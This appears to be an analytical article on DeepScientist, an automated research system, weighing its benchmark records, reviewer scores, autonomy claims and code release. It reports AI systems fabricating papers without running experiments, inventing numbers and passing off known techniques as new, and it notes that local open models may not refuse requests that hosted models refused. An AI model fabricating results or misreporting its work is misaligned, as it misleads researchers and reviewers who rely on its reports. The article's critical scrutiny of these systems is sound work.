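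Weng and colleagues also report that PA-Detect takes 60 milliseconds per text, compared with 117 for Binoculars. Much of that advantage probably comes from the starting method, Fast-DetectGPT, which was already about 1.8 times as fast as Binoculars in the T-Detect paper's tests.

A stronger version of Binoculars was available for comparison. It uses a two-dimensional approach that scores each text once as written and once in a version that keeps only the content. The T-Detect paper reports a score of 0.873 for this version, higher than PA-Detect's. The following table combines the RAID scores from the group's papers, which report identical results for the detectors they have in common.

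| Detector | Designed by | Trained on labelled examples | AUROC on RAID |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Fast-DetectGPT | People | No | 0.792 |
| T-Detect | DeepScientist | No | 0.798 |
| Binoculars | People | No | 0.800 |
| RADAR | People | Yes | 0.828 |
| Two-dimensional Fast-DetectGPT | People | Yes | 0.854 |
| TDT | DeepScientist | Yes | 0.855 |
| PA-Detect | DeepScientist | Unclear | 0.863 |
| Two-dimensional Binoculars | People | Yes | 0.873 |
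| Two-dimensional T-Detect | Both | Yes | 0.876 |

The two-dimensional detectors require more work. A program first removes function words and marks of style to produce the content-only version. The detector then scores both versions, and a regression model trained on the development set combines the scores. This extra work is a good reason to list them separately from detectors that read a text only once, and PA-Detect has the best score among the single-reading detectors. But the group had published the 0.873 result in July 2025, two months before it presented PA-Detect's 0.863 as a new state of the art. In the group's own papers, the best detector that used any of DeepScientist's work beat the best human-designed one by 0.003.

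## How reviewers and later researchers judged it

DeepScientist wrote five papers, one each on A2P, ACRA and the three detectors. To judge them, Weng and colleagues recruited three researchers who work on language models. Two had reviewed for ICLR 2025, and ICLR had invited the third to be an area chair, the person who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. The three reviewers used ICLR's scoring system, couldn't see each other's scores and spent an average of 55 minutes on each paper. Nobody replied to their criticisms, whereas authors would at the real conference.

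On the ten-point rating scale, 5 means borderline reject and 6 means borderline accept. The other scores run from 1 to 4.

| Paper | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Three ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TDT | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5, 6, 6 | 5.67 |
| A2P | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 5, 6, 6 | 5.67 |
| T-Detect | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 |
| PA-Detect | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3, 5, 5 | 4.33 |
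| ACRA | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3, 5, 5 | 4.33 |
| Average of the five | 2.27 | 2.53 | 2.40 | | 5.00 |
| Average ICLR 2025 submission | 2.59 | 2.36 | 2.62 | | 5.08 |

The group published only the mean and variance of each paper's ratings, but each pair fits just one set of three whole-number ratings, which the table gives. No reviewer rated any paper above borderline accept. The average ICLR submission is also a modest standard, since the conference rejects most submissions. The reviewer acting as area chair decided whether to accept each paper, but Weng and colleagues don't report those decisions.

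Two of the three headline records, those in text detection and generation speed, come from the two lowest-rated papers. Both papers scored 1.67 for soundness, far below the conference average.

According to the group's summary of the written reviews, the reviewers unanimously praised the methods as novel and as real advances on the state of the art. They also complained that the papers often left out essential baselines and closely related work, used too few standard benchmarks, and had too few ablations to support their claims. The scores match the complaints better than the praise. Contribution, which covers novelty and significance, averaged 2.40, below the 2.62 for ordinary submissions. Presentation was the only category in which the machine-written papers scored above average.

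A missing baseline weakens a claimed record more than it weakens an interesting idea, because a record depends entirely on which methods it was measured against. The panel's complaint therefore bears directly on the group's main claim.

Weng and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.739 for the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the ratings in the table give about 0.22 with the standard formula for numerical scores and about 0.37 with the version for ranks. The reviewers never differed by more than two points on a paper, but the papers' average scores were also close together, so their order in the table is uncertain.

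The reviewers had some connection to the group, as they also analysed the 300 failed trials for it. In 55 minutes, a reviewer can notice a missing experiment but would hardly have time to rerun code. T-Detect's contribution score was slightly above the conference average, although its main formula can't change a detector's AUROC.

### A machine reviewer's verdict

The group also scored the five papers with DeepReviewer, a language model that imitates peer review. *DeepReview* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind it, and three of that paper's four authors also co-wrote the DeepScientist paper. DeepReviewer gave the five papers an average rating of 5.90 and accepted three of them. It accepted none of 28 papers from five other systems, whose average ratings ranged from 2.33 for AI Scientist-v2 to 4.63 for Zochi.

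If the three acceptances had fallen at random among the 33 papers, all three would have gone to DeepScientist only about 0.2% of the time, so small samples alone don't explain this result. But the samples may not represent what each system usually produces. Weng and colleagues warn that other groups may have picked which papers to make public. This would normally favour the rivals, since people tend to show their best work. DeepScientist's papers were also selected, because it wrote up methods that had already beaten a baseline, on three tasks where people had prepared working code.

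DeepReviewer's average rating was also 0.9 points higher than the human panel's. Among the other scores, the gap was largest for soundness (2.90 against the panel's 2.27), where the panel had its most serious complaints. DeepScientist uses a language model as a reviewer when choosing ideas, so its papers may be more likely to score well with such models.

The scores for AI Scientist-v2 offer a possible check on DeepReviewer. The comparison included three of that system's papers, the same number that Sakana AI had submitted to an ICLR workshop. DeepReviewer gave the three an average of 2.33, and the lowest possible rating is 1, so none of them can have received more than 5. If these were the workshop papers, human reviewers had given one of them 6.33. Workshop reviewers apply a lower standard, which could account for some of the difference.

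Other groups also use DeepReviewer. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes another automated research system, whose developers used DeepReviewer to compare it with the same five rivals, but not with DeepScientist. Their use of DeepReviewer suggests that it is a convenient common measure, but doesn't establish that its assessments are right.

Automated reviewers are fallible. Sakana AI tested its own on thousands of real conference decisions and reported a balanced accuracy of 69%, comparable to human reviewers. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would score 50%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites BadScientist, a study in which agents fabricated papers without running any experiments. Some automated reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Acceptance by an automated reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a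 paper's experiments are sound, or even that they took place.

### What the ICLR acceptance covers

The main paper, by Weng and colleagues, describes the system and includes the five generated papers as part of its evidence. ICLR accepted it as a poster, which means that the conference considered it worth publishing, not that A2P, ACRA or any of the detectors would have passed as a separate submission. The panel's ratings suggest that most would not have. Acceptance also doesn't verify the benchmark scores, since conference reviewers don't normally repeat experiments, let alone month-long runs that cost $100,000.

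Similarly, *Nature* published a paper about *The AI Scientist* in March 2026, although only one of the system's three workshop papers had scored well enough for acceptance.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how researchers used a research system to extend a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. The system helped produce one paper, which the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted for a talk in its main programme. The researchers had checked and edited the manuscript thoroughly before submitting it, and they describe the system as a tool and themselves as the authors. So although the acceptance is good evidence for the paper, it is weaker evidence of what the system can do alone.

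### Tests and comparisons by outsiders

Independent tests of the whole system seem to be rare. Until March 2026 only invited users could run it, which made it hard to use as a baseline. Other systems, such as AI-Researcher and AI Scientist-v2, were easier to obtain. Both are among the baselines in *EvoScientist* (2026), which uses 30 research questions collected from experienced AI researchers.

*AutoSOTA* (2026), which presents a rival system, briefly criticized DeepScientist along with both versions of The AI Scientist and Google's AI Co-Scientist. It argued that such systems often concentrate on ideas or writing and lack the robust execution needed to improve reliably on highly competitive baselines. This is only partly fair to DeepScientist, which ran more than a thousand trials against fixed baselines, so execution was central to its design. But coding errors ended many of those trials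 early, which supports the point about reliability. The paper also used the criticism to explain why the field needed AutoSOTA.

Later reports of machines beating published methods have been broader. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports improving on human-designed baselines in 86 of 107 research problems from leading conferences (80.4%), by an average of 25.2%. A few favourable choices of task matter much less among 107 problems than among DeepScientist's three. Its developers acknowledge that ScientistTwo's papers don't consistently reach the level of spotlight or oral presentations, and they want to move beyond "local algorithmic refinements". Weng and colleagues claimed to have gone beyond such refinements a year earlier, on much narrower evidence.

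### How much of the work was autonomous

According to the notice in Weng and colleagues' TDT paper, the system's claimed 95% of the work covers the initial idea, the experiments and their analysis, the literature review, the manuscript, the main figures and the code repository.

Share of the labour is a poor measure of autonomy. Choosing a task and a baseline takes little time compared with 600 trials, but it determines which record the system can break. A more useful figure would be the number of results that the three supervisors corrected or threw out. If they rejected two of the 1,100, the system could nearly have worked alone, whereas 200 rejections would mean its success depended on the supervisors. Weng and colleagues give no such count, so their description of the process as "fully autonomous" remains untested. On the project page, they went further and described discovery "without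 human intervention", which doesn't fit their own account of the supervision.

The papers also differ in how they name the system as an author. Weng and colleagues' first version of the A2P paper, dated 12 September 2025, lists "Alva West" of Westlake University as first author and has no notice about the system's share of the work. Readers couldn't tell from that author list that a machine had done most of the work. The public listing for the 23 September revision has the same first author, but the paper with the 95% notice lists DeepScientist first. The surname West also appears in the TDT paper's mistaken citation of T-Detect. The main paper lists seven people as authors and doesn't include the system.

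Researchers elsewhere have had trouble removing people from the research process. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI do research as autonomously as possible, and its authors still had to intervene at key points. ResearAI, the name under which the DeepScientist group publishes its software, now asks users to disclose substantial AI assistance and suggests an acknowledgment saying that human authors remain responsible for all judgments, claims and results.

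### What outsiders can inspect

In 2025 the group planned to release the parts of DeepScientist that search for discoveries and withhold the part that writes papers. The planned licence would have banned harmful research and required a person to supervise the whole process and take full responsibility for the output. Weng and colleagues also promised to publish all of the roughly 5,000 ideas and 1,100 experimental logs some time after November 2025, and the system's core code after that. Weng said they were cautious because he wasn't sure the benefits to academia outweighed the risks.

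The early command-line program, ResearAI's *DeepScientist CLI Tool*, worked only with a token for the group's hosted service, which was open to the first 30 invited users. At the beginning of March 2026, the project page still had no software releases, and the group had not yet released the ideas and logs it had promised.

On 24 March the group released version 1.5, which people can install and run on their own computers. The release departs from the 2025 plan in two ways. Weng and colleagues put it under Apache-2.0, a standard open licence that doesn't require supervision or ban particular kinds of research. Version 1.5 also drafts papers, and on the project page the group advertises help with writing, review and polishing figures. The new writing tools may differ from the module the group withheld, but they make it easier to do what the group had wanted to prevent.

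Another safeguard depends on which language model a user chooses. In the 2025 study, Weng and colleagues asked the system to research computer viruses, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the models refused every time. The new version can work with several coding agents. ResearAI also points users to instructions for connecting Ollama, a program for running open models locally, and those models may not refuse the same requests.

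The description of version 1.6.0 calls the system "fully open-source" but doesn't mention the promised ideas and logs, which would help outsiders more than the new code. The logs could show how many processors each trial used, why trials failed, which 21 ideas counted as successes, and whether the 100 random trials per task produced no successes. Running the 2026 software can't settle those questions, because it is a later version and its recommended coding agent is OpenAI's Codex, whereas the original runs used Claude Code. A month-long run with it would be a valuable new test, but not a replication. The code for A2P, T-Detect and TDT is public, so people can check those methods without repeating the search that found them.

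ResearAI compares DeepScientist with 13 other systems in a table, and only DeepScientist has a tick in all six columns. The columns cover features such as a map of the research and support for messaging channels, but none measures the quality of the results. "Less fabrication" is still on the list of planned improvements.

### Automated research and peer review

A machine can now write a paper for far less than it costs to have people review one properly. DeepScientist's final write-up cost about $50 per paper, excluding the experiments. If each of the group's three reviewers spent 55 minutes on each paper, each paper took almost three hours of expert time. At that rate, reviewing one paper for each of the 86 problems that ScientistTwo advanced would take about 240 hours, without rerunning any code.

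*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* warns that research output could outgrow the capacity to judge it independently, especially when similar tools do both the research and the reviewing. Authors could then improve their scores by writing for the reviewer instead of doing better science. It cites Li and colleagues, who found that changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content can alter an automated reviewer's score.

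Errors in generated papers can be hard to see. Beel and colleagues, in a study that *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* also cites, examined seven manuscripts from Sakana AI's system and found incorrect or invented numbers in four, even though the experiments had run successfully. The system had also presented established techniques as new. These findings concern an older system, but they show that a working script and a finished manuscript are not enough to make a paper's claims reliable. DeepScientist's supervisors inspected every result, but the published papers still contain tables that can't all be correct.

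*AutoResearch* (2026), by the developers of another system, proposes judging automated research by whether it stays grounded in evidence from the first idea to the conclusion, as well as by how much of the work is automated. For DeepScientist, that would mean tracing each claim in a paper back through the logs to the experiment behind it, which is another reason the unpublished logs matter.

ResearAI now distributes both DeepScientist, which drafts papers, and a newer version of DeepReviewer, which reviews them and suggests revisions. Authors may find this feedback useful before they submit, but if they revise a paper to satisfy DeepReviewer, a different reviewer would need to judge whether it had improved.
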